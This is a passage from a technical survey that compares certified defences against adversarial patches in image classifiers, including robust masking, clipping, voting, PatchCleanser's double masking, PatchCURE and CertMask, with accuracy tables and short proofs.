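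Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from changing the network. On ImageNet, replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet-17 lowers accuracy by 19.6 points. Adding masking lowers it by another 1.9 points, and adding clipping instead lowers it by another 7.0. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding losses are 11.6, 1.5 and 1.2 points.

Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the dataset. Using masked BagNet-17 against a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues certified 91.4% of images in a dataset of cats and dogs, 83.5% in one of five kinds of flower, and 26.0% in ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Similarity between ImageNet classes probably explains part of the drop. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rises to 43.8% if a prediction counts as correct when the true label is in the top two, and to 52.9% for the top five. So for almost 18% of images, the ordinary certificate fails even though the patch, wherever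 it is placed, can push at most one wrong class above the true one.

The gap between the rules also changes with the size of the patch. These are the certified accuracies for patches of 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels:

| Defence | ImageNette: 1%, 2%, 3% | ImageNet: 1%, 2%, 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, BagNet-17 | 89.0, 86.7, 83.0 | 32.3, 26.0, 19.7 |
| Masking, bands | 83.1, 79.9, 76.8 | 19.7, 15.7, 12.5 |
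| Clipped BagNet | 74.6, 60.9, 45.9 | 13.4, 7.1, 3.1 |
| Voting, bands | 82.3, 79.1, 75.7 | 17.7, 14.0, 11.2 |

On ImageNette, Clipped BagNet loses 28.7 points of certified accuracy between the smallest and the largest patch, while the other three lose between 6 and 7. By the window formula, a 1% patch can corrupt 25 of BagNet-17's locations and a 3% patch can corrupt 49, so the lead that clipping needs nearly doubles, from 50 to 98. The lead that masking needs depends on the true class's best remaining window. If the strongest locations are close together, a small window already contains most of them, so this lead grows more slowly than the window's area.

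### Voting and masking on the same bands

The two rows for bands come closest to a controlled comparison of the aggregation rules. Xiang and colleagues used Levine and Feizi's released trained networks, retrained the ImageNet one for ImageNette, and changed how the head combines the results. In the main table, certified accuracy is higher with masking than with voting by 1.7 percentage points on ImageNet, 0.8 on ImageNette and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

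Even these small gains overstate the effect of masking, because the masked version also adds up confidences instead of votes. When Xiang and colleagues masked votes, they certified 79.4% of ImageNette images, compared with 79.1% for plain voting. ImageNette has 3,925 validation images, so the difference is about a dozen. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 56.8% and 56.2%. Across all the patch sizes they tried on these two datasets, masking votes raised certified accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

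Levine and Feizi reported 57.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their method, the baseline here. That is 1.4 points above the rerun and almost equal to the 57.7% for masked confidences. They tested on 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance could account for much of the discrepancy with the rerun. Chance matters less when comparing the two rules within the rerun, because both classified the same images.

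Voting on bands also used the count-only certificate. The location-aware one, which added 3 to 4 points for BagCert, would probably add much less here. Masking certifies every image that the location-aware check certifies on the same votes, so the gain from masking votes is a ceiling on what the check could add. (The ceiling is approximate, because Levine and Feizi let a band abstain or vote for several classes.)

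Bands may benefit so little because each ImageNet band shares 24 of its 25 pixel columns with the next, so neighbouring bands tend to vote alike. Some window is then likely to contain only votes for the true class, in which case the location-aware check gains nothing over the count. BagCert classifies small squares instead, and a window of them is more likely to contain some wrong or missing votes.

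### Clipping and masking on BagNet

Masked BagNet and Clipped BagNet differ in training as well as in their rule. Xiang and colleagues trained their network for a further round with part of the evidence masked, and they also report what masking achieves without that round. This splits the difference between the two defences into two steps:

| Dataset | Clipping, ordinary training | Masking, ordinary training | Masking, masked training |
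|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 49.5, 7.1 | 54.4, 13.3 | 54.6, 26.0 |
| ImageNette | 94.9, 60.9 | 93.9, 83.8 | 95.0, 86.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2, 9.3 | 82.6, 31.7 | 83.9, 47.3 |

With ordinary training, switching from clipping to masking adds 6.2 points of certified accuracy on ImageNet, 22.9 on ImageNette and 22.4 on CIFAR-10. Masked training then adds 12.7, 2.9 and 15.6 points respectively. Masked training therefore accounts for two thirds of masked BagNet's lead over Clipped BagNet on ImageNet, while nearly all of the lead on ImageNette comes from the switch to masking.

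But the first step changes how the head treats logits as well as whether it deletes a window. Clipped BagNet passes every logit through its tanh curve, whereas the masked version sets negative logits to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The curve shrinks large logits even on clean images, which may explain why Clipped BagNet's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 5 points below that of masking with the same kind of training. Xiang and colleagues ran Clipped BagNet with its authors' recommended settings, but a curve that suits one network's logits may suit another's badly, so the 9.3% on CIFAR-10 could partly reflect a poor fit.

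Masking would certify at least as many images as clipping if both used the same clipped logits. How many more is unknown, because nobody seems to have masked Clipped BagNet's values or tuned a hard ceiling on the network that Xiang and colleagues used for masking.

### Training with the strongest window masked

Xiang and colleagues call their extra 20 epochs of training "provable adversarial training", although this training never generates a patch. The network learns to classify each training image without the 6 by 6 window that most supports the true class, which imitates the deletion in the certificate.

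Under ordinary training, a network can rely on one decisive detail, such as a dog's face, so it may learn little from the legs or the tail. When the face is missing from the sum, the network has to predict from the legs and tail, which spreads the evidence over more of the object.

The gain is largest on datasets where many images were classified correctly but not certified. After ordinary training, these made up 41% of images in ImageNet and 51% in CIFAR-10, but only 10% in ImageNette. Clean accuracy also rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points on all three datasets, probably because the masking rule deletes the true class's strongest window even on clean images, so the training prepared the network to classify those too.

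The mask may not account for all of the improvement. The network with masked training received 20 extra epochs, and there is no result for 20 extra epochs without a mask. The 12.7-point gain on ImageNet seems too large to come from extra training alone, since clean accuracy hardly changed, but extra training could explain part of the 2.9-point gain on ImageNette.

Masked training is impractical for the band classifier because it needs the evidence from every location to find the strongest window, and running the classifier on all 299 bands of every training image would take too long. Levine and Feizi therefore trained on a sample of bands, as did Xiang and colleagues. The main table thus compares a BagNet trained with masking to a band classifier trained without it. Without masked training, masked BagNet certifies 13.3% of ImageNet images, fewer than either masking on bands (15.7%) or voting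 on bands (14.0%).

Masked training might also help clipping and voting, because a network that spreads its evidence should give the correct class a larger lead outside any window. None of these papers tests this, so the gap between 26.0% and 7.1% may not come only from the difference between masking and clipping.

### How BagCert's votes can beat masking

On CIFAR-10, BagCert certifies 60% of images by voting, while masking certifies 47.3% with BagNet-17 and 57.7% with bands. This does not contradict the result that masking certifies at least as many images as voting, because that result assumes the same evidence for both. Metzen and Yatsura trained their network for the lead in votes that the certificate needs, and they built it for small images:

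| CIFAR-10 | BagCert | Masked BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 × 32 pixels | enlarged to 192 × 192 |
| Original pixels seen by one location | 7 × 7 | about 3 × 3 |
| Number of locations | 32 × 32 | 22 × 22 |
| Locations that a 5 × 5 patch can corrupt | 121 (11.8%) | 36 (7.4%) |
| Training on CIFAR-10 | 350 epochs from scratch | 20 epochs from ImageNet weights, then 20 with masks |

The patch reaches a larger share of BagCert's locations, but each location covers about six times as many original pixels. In a CIFAR-10 image, a square of 7 by 7 pixels can show an ear or a wheel, while one of 3 by 3 shows little more than a colour or an edge. A network with the larger squares can ignore how strong the evidence at each location is, because more of its locations are right.

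The certificate also accounts for some of the difference. With the count-only check, BagCert would certify about 57% on CIFAR-10, roughly the same as voting on bands.

BagCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 22.9%, compared with 13.3% for masking with ordinary training and 26.0% for masking with masked training. The two networks are more alike here, with receptive fields of 17 pixels and inputs of 224 by 224. BagCert has a finer grid (56 by 56 locations), but a 2% patch corrupts about 5% of the map in either network. Training for the certificate seems to matter more than the choice between voting and masking, though BagCert was also trained from scratch and its clean accuracy was 9 points lower.

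Masking BagCert's votes would certify at least 60% of CIFAR-10 images, but it might reduce clean accuracy. Ideally, the network would train with the mask.

### Logits, confidences and votes

The kind of evidence that PatchGuard masks affects accuracy more than the choice between voting and masking did on bands. The patch sizes are the same as in the main table.

| Network | Evidence | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
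|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | logits | 95.0, 86.7 | 83.9, 47.3 |
| BagNet-17 | confidences | 87.9, 77.9 | 69.6, 38.0 |
| BagNet-17 | votes | 85.8, 74.1 | 66.5, 34.6 |
| Bands | logits | 92.1, 68.9 | 84.3, 39.0 |
| Bands | confidences | 92.1, 79.9 | 84.6, 57.7 |
| Bands | votes | 91.8, 79.4 | 83.8, 56.8 |

Logits work best for BagNet, while for bands confidences work best and votes do nearly as well. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. BagNet's training loss depends on the average of all local logits, so training adjusts how strongly each location counts relative to the others, and no location has to be right by itself. Converting the logits to confidences or votes discards these relative strengths.

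The band classifier has a separate loss for each band. This trains it to give a sensible confidence for each band, but does not make the size of the logits comparable between bands. Once a band is clearly a dog, its logit for "dog" can be 10 or 30 with almost no effect on the loss. Adding up these logits therefore gives some bands a large weight for no good reason.

For bands, clean accuracy is nearly the same with all three kinds of evidence, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 39.0% to 57.7%. A few oversized logits for the true class do no harm on a clean image, but under attack the patch can erase some of them and the mask can remove others.

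Xiang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy for BagNet, training it on averaged confidences or votes, but the resulting networks performed poorly. BagCert suggests that optimisation is the difficulty, since a similar network learns to vote when training replaces the gradient of the step function with a smooth one.

### The receptive field

Xiang and colleagues also used three versions of BagNet to measure how receptive field size affects masking. The clean accuracies below are ranges because they vary with the size of the mask, which grows with the patch.

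| Network | ImageNette: clean | ImageNette: certified at 1%, 2%, 3% | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: certified at 0.4%, 2.4%, 6.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 96.3–96.5 | 88.9, 86.0, 82.1 | 88–90 | 61.0, 42.7, 20.6 |
| BagNet-17 | 94.8–95.2 | 89.0, 86.7, 83.0 | 83–85 | 63.8, 47.3, 26.8 |
| BagNet-9 | 91.5–92.1 | 85.5, 82.8, 79.8 | 75–76 | 62.4, 51.7, 37.5 |

On ImageNette, BagNet-33 and BagNet-17 certify nearly the same number of images, but BagNet-33 has higher clean accuracy. A defender would have little reason to choose BagNet-17's smaller receptive field on this dataset unless larger patches were likely. BagNet-9 is worse on both measures because each of its local features covers too little of the image.

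On CIFAR-10 the trade-off is much steeper. Against the largest patch, which is 8 by 8 pixels (48 by 48 after enlargement), BagNet-9's certified accuracy is 17 points higher than BagNet-33's, but its clean accuracy is about 13 points lower. By the window formula, this patch can corrupt 25% of BagNet-33's locations, 13% of BagNet-17's and 9% of BagNet-9's. The true class can lose twice that share once its own mask is applied, so in the worst case BagNet-33 has to recognise the object from half of the map.

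The best receptive field for certification therefore depends on the expected patch size. On CIFAR-10, BagNet-17 is best against the smallest patch and BagNet-9 against the other two. The networks use the same rule and similar training, yet they differ by up to 17 points. These differences are again larger than the gain from masking on bands.

### Running time

In the original measurements, masking added 37% to BagNet-17's running time and 4% to the band classifier's. The later tests for PatchCURE suggest that BagNet's overhead can be much smaller. On one workstation graphics card, with images in batches of four, Xiang and colleagues measured these speeds on ImageNet:

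| System | Images per second |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 295.5 |
| BagNet-17, undefended | 192.0 |
| Clipped BagNet | 181.5 |
| BagCert | 181.4 |
| Masking, BagNet-17 | 177.4 |
| Voting, bands | 1.5 |

Masking takes about 2% longer per image than clipping or BagCert's voting, so speed is hardly a reason to choose between them. The network affects speed far more, since voting on bands takes over a hundred times as long as voting in BagCert.

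The same tests compare the speed of BagNet and ResNet-50. Both take between 11 and 12 milliseconds to process a single image. In batches of four, BagNet-17 takes about one and a half times as long as ResNet-50, though it performs nearly four times as many arithmetic operations.

### Choosing a rule from these figures

The main table can help readers choose a defence to use unchanged against a single square patch of about the stated size. Its results favour masked BagNet for photographs of ordinary resolution and BagCert for very small images. The table is poorly suited to comparing the aggregation rules themselves, because the rows also differ in architecture, training, evidence, certificate and input size (on ImageNet, 299 pixels for bands and 224 for the BagNets).

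Since certified accuracy is a lower bound, a higher figure may mean a tighter proof rather than a model that is harder to attack, as with BagCert's location-aware certificate. Retraining alone can also change certified accuracy by more than the choice of aggregation rule does. Salman and colleagues reached 18.3% on ImageNet by retraining the band classifier for voting, well above the 15.7% for masking with the original network.

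A fair test would train a separate copy of one architecture for each rule and use a location-aware certificate for all of them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with a modern network. Recent work has mostly addressed other questions. Jacob and colleagues, for example, mask the image itself and extend the guarantee to several labels.

The closest modern result comes from PatchCURE (Xiang et al.), which retrained BagNet-17 from scratch with a newer training recipe and random masks on the feature map. It also replaced robust masking with double-masking, which compares the predictions made with different windows deleted. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, the new version reached 65.4% clean and 44.1% certified accuracy, up from 54.6% and 26.0% in 2020.

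The improvement in clean accuracy seems to come entirely from training. The undefended BagNet-17 improved from 56.5% to 67.3%, and each defence reduced clean accuracy by 1.9 points. The 18-point rise in certified accuracy is harder to attribute because the rule and the training changed together. A better network produces more evidence for the true class everywhere, which would have helped the old rule too.

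After retraining, larger receptive fields still raised clean accuracy and lowered certified accuracy. BagNet-33 reached 70.8% clean and 42.2% certified accuracy, and BagNet-45, with a receptive field of 45 pixels, reached 72.4% and 34.9%. Going from 17 to 33 pixels gained 5.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.9 points of certified accuracy, while going from 33 to 45 pixels gained 1.6 and lost 7.3.

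## Masking the image instead of the features

Even after retraining, BagNet-17 labels only 67.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly, while an ordinary vision transformer reaches 83.7%. No aggregation rule can recover that difference, because the small receptive fields have already discarded the information. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids small receptive fields. It makes copies of the image with different parts masked, runs an ordinary network on each copy, and combines only the resulting labels. The proof does not depend on the network's internals, so the defender can use any classifier.

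### Double masking, step by step

The defender first needs a set of masks in which at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch lies. Placing a mask at every possible position would work, but each mask requires a run of the network. PatchCleanser instead moves the mask in steps of $s$ pixels and makes it $p + s - 1$ pixels wide, where $p$ is the width of the patch. A mask of that width hides any patch that starts at the mask's left edge or up to $s - 1$ pixels to the right of it, and the next mask covers the next $s$ starting positions.

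For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the default is six positions along each side. This gives steps of 33 pixels and 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each of which hides about 8% of the image. The defence then works as follows:

1. It applies each mask by itself and classifies the 36 masked copies. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one. It leaves that mask in place, adds every mask from the set in turn, and classifies the results. If the label stays the same under every second mask, it returns that label.
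3. If no label passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the network classify it as "cat". In one masked copy, the mask hides the whole patch, and the network labels that copy "dog". The other copies still contain at least part of the patch, and the network labels most of them "cat". The defence tests the "dog" label by adding second masks to that copy, and the label stays "dog" because the patch is already hidden. If the attacker has also made the network label one copy "fox", that label fails the test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the label changes to "dog".

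### Why agreement under every pair of masks is enough

Write $f$ for the network and $x \odot m$ for the image $x$ with mask $m$ applied. Xiang and colleagues call the condition for a certificate two-mask correctness:

$$f(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1 ,$$

where $y$ is the true label. The two masks may be the same one, so the condition also covers single masks.

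Let $x'$ be any patched version of $x$, and let $m^*$ be a mask that hides the whole patch. The two images are identical once $m^*$ is applied, and remain so under a second mask, so $f(x' \odot m^*) = y$ and $f(x' \odot m^* \odot m) = y$ for every other mask $m$. The defence could return a wrong label in only three ways, and each leads to a contradiction.

- In step 1, all the single-mask labels would have to be wrong, but $m^*$ gives $y$.
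- In step 2, some mask $m$ would have to give the same wrong label under every second mask, but adding $m^*$ gives $y$.
- In step 3, the most common label would have to be wrong. Then $m^*$ is one of the masks tested in step 2. Its label $y$ survives every second mask, so the defence would have returned $y$ before reaching step 3.

The check needs the network's label on 666 masked copies of the clean image, 630 with two different masks and 36 with one.

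Checking agreement under single masks would take much less computation, but it can't be enough for a defence that has to return the right label. Suppose parcels carry their destination letter in two opposite corners, and a network classifies them by whichever letters are visible. A parcel marked A A gets the label A under every single mask, because one mask hides at most one letter, and a parcel marked B B always gets B. A parcel marked A B could then be an A A parcel with a sticker over the second letter, or a B B parcel with a sticker over the first. The image is the same in both cases, so no rule can return the right label for both. Checking pairs of masks avoids this problem because a pair can hide both corners. The two clean parcels then look alike, so at most one of them can pass the check.

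### How the rule differs from voting and from deleting features

A majority vote over the 36 masked copies would not be a reliable defence. At about 95% of the possible positions of a 32-pixel patch, exactly one mask hides all of it, so the attacker may control the other 35 labels. Column voting can be certified because a patch reaches only a minority of the bands. Double masking needs only one copy without the patch, which it identifies by checking that the label stays the same under further masks. It returns the most common label only if no other label passes that test, and on a certified image that label is then always correct.

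PatchGuard's robust masking is closer to double masking, since its proof also removes two regions of evidence for the true class. But double masking hides the same two regions from every class, while robust masking deletes a separate window for each class, so evidence for another class can remain where evidence for the true class is lost.

In the earlier row of ten locations, "cat" and "dog" tied at 15 points each in robust masking's comparison when the patch covered locations 3 and 4. Removing locations 3 to 6 from both classes leaves "cat" with 12 points, and "dog" wins.

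The same holds in general. Write $v_{i,c}$ for non-negative evidence, as before, and suppose that robust masking with $T = 0$ certifies an image. Then for every patch window $R$ and every second window $Q$,

$$\sum_{i \notin R \cup Q} v_{i,y} \;>\; \sum_{i \notin R} v_{i,c} \;\ge\; \sum_{i \notin R \cup Q} v_{i,c} .$$

The outer terms show that the true class has the highest score with both windows removed. For a network that sums its local evidence, this is two-mask correctness. So if both rules use the same windows on the same evidence, double masking certifies every image that robust masking does.

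Masking the image has another advantage over masking the features, because the network runs again on the remaining pixels and can use them differently. If a mask hides a dog's face, the network may give more weight to the tail. Masking the features only subtracts the window's contribution from the sum.

### ImageNet results and cost

The final version of PatchCleanser gives these results on ImageNet, as clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy in per cent:

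| Network | Undefended | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 84.8 | 84.1, 66.4 | 83.9, 62.1 | 83.8, 59.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.3 | 81.7, 58.4 | 81.6, 53.0 | 81.4, 50.0 |
| ResMLP | 80.2 | 79.6, 58.4 | 79.4, 53.8 | 79.3, 50.7 |

(The first version gave 83.8% and 60.4% for the transformer against a 2% patch.) The defence lowers clean accuracy by about one point, and the transformer's certified accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy of any defence in the 2020–21 table. Against a 2% patch, ViT-B's certified accuracy is 9 points higher than ResNet-50's, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the transformer's greater tolerance of hidden pixels.

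The results behind these averages differ widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of a hamster but only 4% of those labelled "screen". Small objects do worse than large ones, as one would expect, since a patch can cover a small object completely.

Certified accuracy falls fairly slowly as the patch grows. It is 46.1% against a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and still 20.5% against one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image. Not knowing the patch's shape reduces it more. Six mask shapes can cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels. With all six, PatchCleanser certified 49.8% of 500 test images, compared with 68.2% for squares alone.

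A plain ViT-B takes 16.7 milliseconds per image, while PatchCleanser takes 672.4, about forty times as long. The 36 runs of the first round take up nearly all of this time, because clean images rarely need much of the second round.

Using fewer masks saves time, but the masks must be larger. With four masks, each must be 128 pixels wide, and a pair can hide almost two thirds of the image. The running time falls to 78.8 milliseconds and certified accuracy falls to 44.3%, while clean accuracy barely changes, at 82.7%.

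An attacked image can take far more computation than a clean one, since an attacker who can't change the label may still be able to trigger many second rounds. Making all 666 predictions would take ViT-B about 11 seconds. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant called challenger masking that prevents this. It picks two masks whose labels disagree, applies both, and keeps the first mask unless the resulting label matches the second mask's. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 35 comparisons. On an image with two-mask correctness, the mask that hides the patch is never eliminated, so the certificate is the same. Clean accuracy is slightly lower because a wrong label has to pass fewer tests.

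### PatchCURE: choosing where in the network to mask

Masking the image requires running the whole network for every mask. Masking the last feature map instead takes only one run, but then every layer needs a small receptive field. PatchCURE, by Xiang and colleagues, allows masking at any point between these two extremes.

A PatchCURE defence splits a network at one layer. The layers before the split run once and have small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only one window of the intermediate feature map. A secure operation, usually double masking, then hides parts of that map. The layers after the split have large receptive fields and run once for each mask or pair of masks. The certificate combines two earlier results. The window formula gives the region of the feature map that a patch can corrupt, and the double-masking proof then applies to features instead of pixels.

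The first stage can be a BagNet or a modified vision transformer. In an ordinary transformer, every token exchanges information with every other, so a patch can affect the entire map after one layer. PatchCURE's version lets tokens exchange information only within groups. The groups are either vertical bands, 32 or 16 pixels wide, or blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. By the window formula, a 32-pixel patch can reach two of the seven wide bands (29% of the map), three of the fourteen narrow ones (21%) or four of the 49 blocks (8%).

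The table shows how the choice of groups and the position of the split affect results on ImageNet against a 2% patch. ViT-B has twelve such layers.

| Groups | Split | Clean | Certified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended ViT-B) | – | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Wide bands | after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Narrow bands | after layer 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| Blocks | after layer 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
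| Wide bands | after layer 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| Wide bands | after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| Wide bands | before layer 1 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| Blocks | before layer 1 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The method in the last row is essentially the same as PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser itself reached 82.5% and 61.1% in this test, slightly below its published figures because the networks here had no extra training data.

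The model in the first defended row is almost as fast as the undefended network. The reported gains of 16 to 23 points come from comparing the three fast transformer versions with PatchGuard, which is about as fast. The transformers' clean accuracy is 16.7 to 23.7 points higher, and their certified accuracy is 18.2 to 21.1 points higher.

However, most of the gain in certified accuracy doesn't depend on the transformer. The retrained BagNet-17 with double masking reaches 44.1% certified accuracy, the same as the version with wide bands. The transformer mainly improves clean accuracy, from 65.4% to 78.3%, and speed.

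Moving the split from the last layer to the first raises the wide-band defence's clean accuracy by 3.9 points and its certified accuracy by 3.6 points, but makes it about ten times slower. Switching from bands to blocks at the first layer adds another 13.8 points of certified accuracy and makes the defence ten times slower again. Neither first-layer version has any layers with small receptive fields, so the difference between them must come from the masks. Presumably the band version still masks full-height strips, which hide far more of the image than a block does.

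A late split therefore lowers clean accuracy, and high certified accuracy requires many small masks and running nearly the whole network for each one. The computation time can instead be used to run a larger network. A ViT-Large with wide bands and the split after its last layer is about as accurate and fast as the ViT-B split after layer 9, but needs more than twice the memory.

### CertMask: one round of masks

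*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove the second round of masking. Its masks overlap so that every possible patch lies completely under at least a chosen number $q$ of them. The paper uses $k$ for this number, but we call it $q$ to avoid confusion with the corruption bound. The computation grows linearly with the number of masks, whereas for double masking it grows quadratically in the worst case.

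Their results look like a large advance over PatchCleanser. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, they report 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy for the vision transformer with $q = 6$, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's certified accuracy. Against a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10, they report 96.4% certified accuracy, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser.

If all the masked copies get the same label, CertMask returns it. If they disagree and one label occurs exactly $q$ times, it returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label. The idea seems to be that the $q$ copies whose masks cover the patch will all get the true label.

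The $q$ copies in which the mask hides the patch will all get the true label if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every mask. But another label can also occur exactly $q$ times, or the true label can occur more often. For example, with $q = 2$ and six masks, two masks hide the patch, and the network labels those copies "dog". If the patch changes the label to "cat" in two of the other copies and has no effect on the last two, "dog" occurs four times and "cat" exactly twice, so the rule returns "cat".

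The four theorems in the paper establish when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed for full coverage. They don't show that the returned label stays the same, and no refinement of the counting rule could guarantee this assuming only that the network is right under single masks. The parcels are a counterexample for any $q$. On the A B parcel, $q$ masks hide one letter and $q$ hide the other, so the two possible true labels have equal support.

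The 75.5% is certified accuracy, which Lyu and colleagues define as the share of images for which their procedure verifies that the prediction can't change. They cite coverage as the sufficient condition, but their own tests suggest that the procedure checks whether every single-mask prediction is correct. For a 3% patch, certified accuracy falls from 78.6% with $q = 1$ to 74.0% with $q = 6$, as would be expected if each new mask is another chance to fail. When they instead repeat the same masks six times, certified accuracy is 78.6%, the same as with $q = 1$.

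That condition guarantees detection, since a patch that changes the label then always causes a disagreement. In the PatchCleanser paper, the *Minority Reports* detection rule certified 74.3% of ImageNet images with a vision transformer, which is close to CertMask's figure. The 13.4-point gap therefore seems to be mostly due to the difference between detecting a patch and recovering the label.

CertMask also has no clear speed advantage at these settings. It uses 48-pixel masks for the 2% patch, and with $q = 6$ its formula then requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser runs the network 36 times on most clean images and at most 666 times on any image. Challenger masking already required computation proportional to the number of masks and had a proof of recovery.

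### Training a network to expect masks

The certificate requires the right label on 666 partly hidden images, so it depends heavily on whether the network was trained on images with hidden regions. By default, PatchCleanser trains with Cutout, which hides two random squares of 128 by 128 pixels in each training image. For ResNet-50, this raised certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% on ImageNet and from 39.4% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet transformer gained less, from 59.4% to 62.1%. The largest gain was on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where ResNet-50 went from 0.9% to 65.3%.

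*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improves on this by choosing the hidden regions more deliberately, a method called Greedy Cutout. Lyu and colleagues quote 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy on ImageNet for its best version.

Traffic signs have the same problem as house numbers. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. They used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 kinds of sign.

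With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified almost nothing because masks over the centre of the image caused too many errors. The small network's error rate was about 3% with a single mask at the border, but 50% to 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. When a mask hides the digits, a limit of 30 looks like a limit of 80, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test were certified.

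Their remedy is to train on images covered with random pairs of the defence's own masks, where one mask in each pair is more likely to come from the central part of the grid. The defence and the certificate do not change. The last two columns show accuracy on images with an actual adversarial patch.

| Network | Training | Clean, defended | Certified | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
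| Small network | ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network | with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defence even made accuracy under attack slightly worse, because the masks confused the network more than the patch did.

The comparison overstates the gain from what is new, because the baseline was trained without masks, whereas PatchCleanser normally uses Cutout. The SVHN results suggest that Cutout alone might have achieved much of the gain. Saxena and colleagues tested 2,000 of the 12,630 images and trained each network once. They optimised the patches against the undefended network, at one random place per image, so the last column is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it. All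 the patches were digital.

It is also unclear how a network recognises a speed limit sign whose digits are hidden. The network must use the visible cues that remain, some of which may be specific to the dataset.

### The best current figures

Among defenses with a sound proof, Greedy Cutout appears to have the highest certified accuracy for recovery on ImageNet, at 64.9% against a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser follows at 62.1%. Both date from 2023 or earlier, and in 2025 Jacob and colleagues still called PatchCleanser the state of the art for single-label images. PatchCURE has the highest certified accuracy among defenses that run nearly as fast as an undefended network, at 47.1%.

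Detection figures are higher. In the PatchCURE tests, ViP, a detector built on vision transformers, certified 74.6%. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) introduces HiCert, which can also certify images whose masked predictions disagree. HiCert raised certified accuracy from 64.9% to 70.1% with one vision transformer and from 55.9% to 73.6% with a ResNet. CertMask's 75.5% is also a detection figure.

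### When aggregating features still has an advantage

PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of 500 ImageNet images against two patches of 1% each. To certify an image against two patches, it needs the right label under every choice of up to four masks, which with 36 masks means 66,711 masked copies of each image. Sums over a feature map take little compute, but they don't help if the remaining evidence is too weak. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE with a BagNet certified no images against two patches of any size.

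Voting used to have one clear advantage because it could certify an image that already carried a patch. MRCert, the masking method of Zhou and colleagues, has largely removed that advantage. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, MRCert is about level with voting on both ordinary certificates (67.4% against 68.6%) and round-trip certificates (28.2% against 28.6%), and its clean accuracy is 8 points higher. Voting and clipping still have the advantage that their predictions don't depend on an assumed patch size.

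The strongest remaining argument for aggregating features is speed. A system that can run the network only once per image has to aggregate features, as PatchCURE's fast versions do, using double masking instead of the older rules. However, this is useful only in a narrow range of speeds. PatchCleanser with four masks takes about five times as long as an undefended transformer. It certifies as many images as PatchCURE with wide bands, and its clean accuracy is 4 points higher, though part of that lead comes from PatchCleanser's extra training data.
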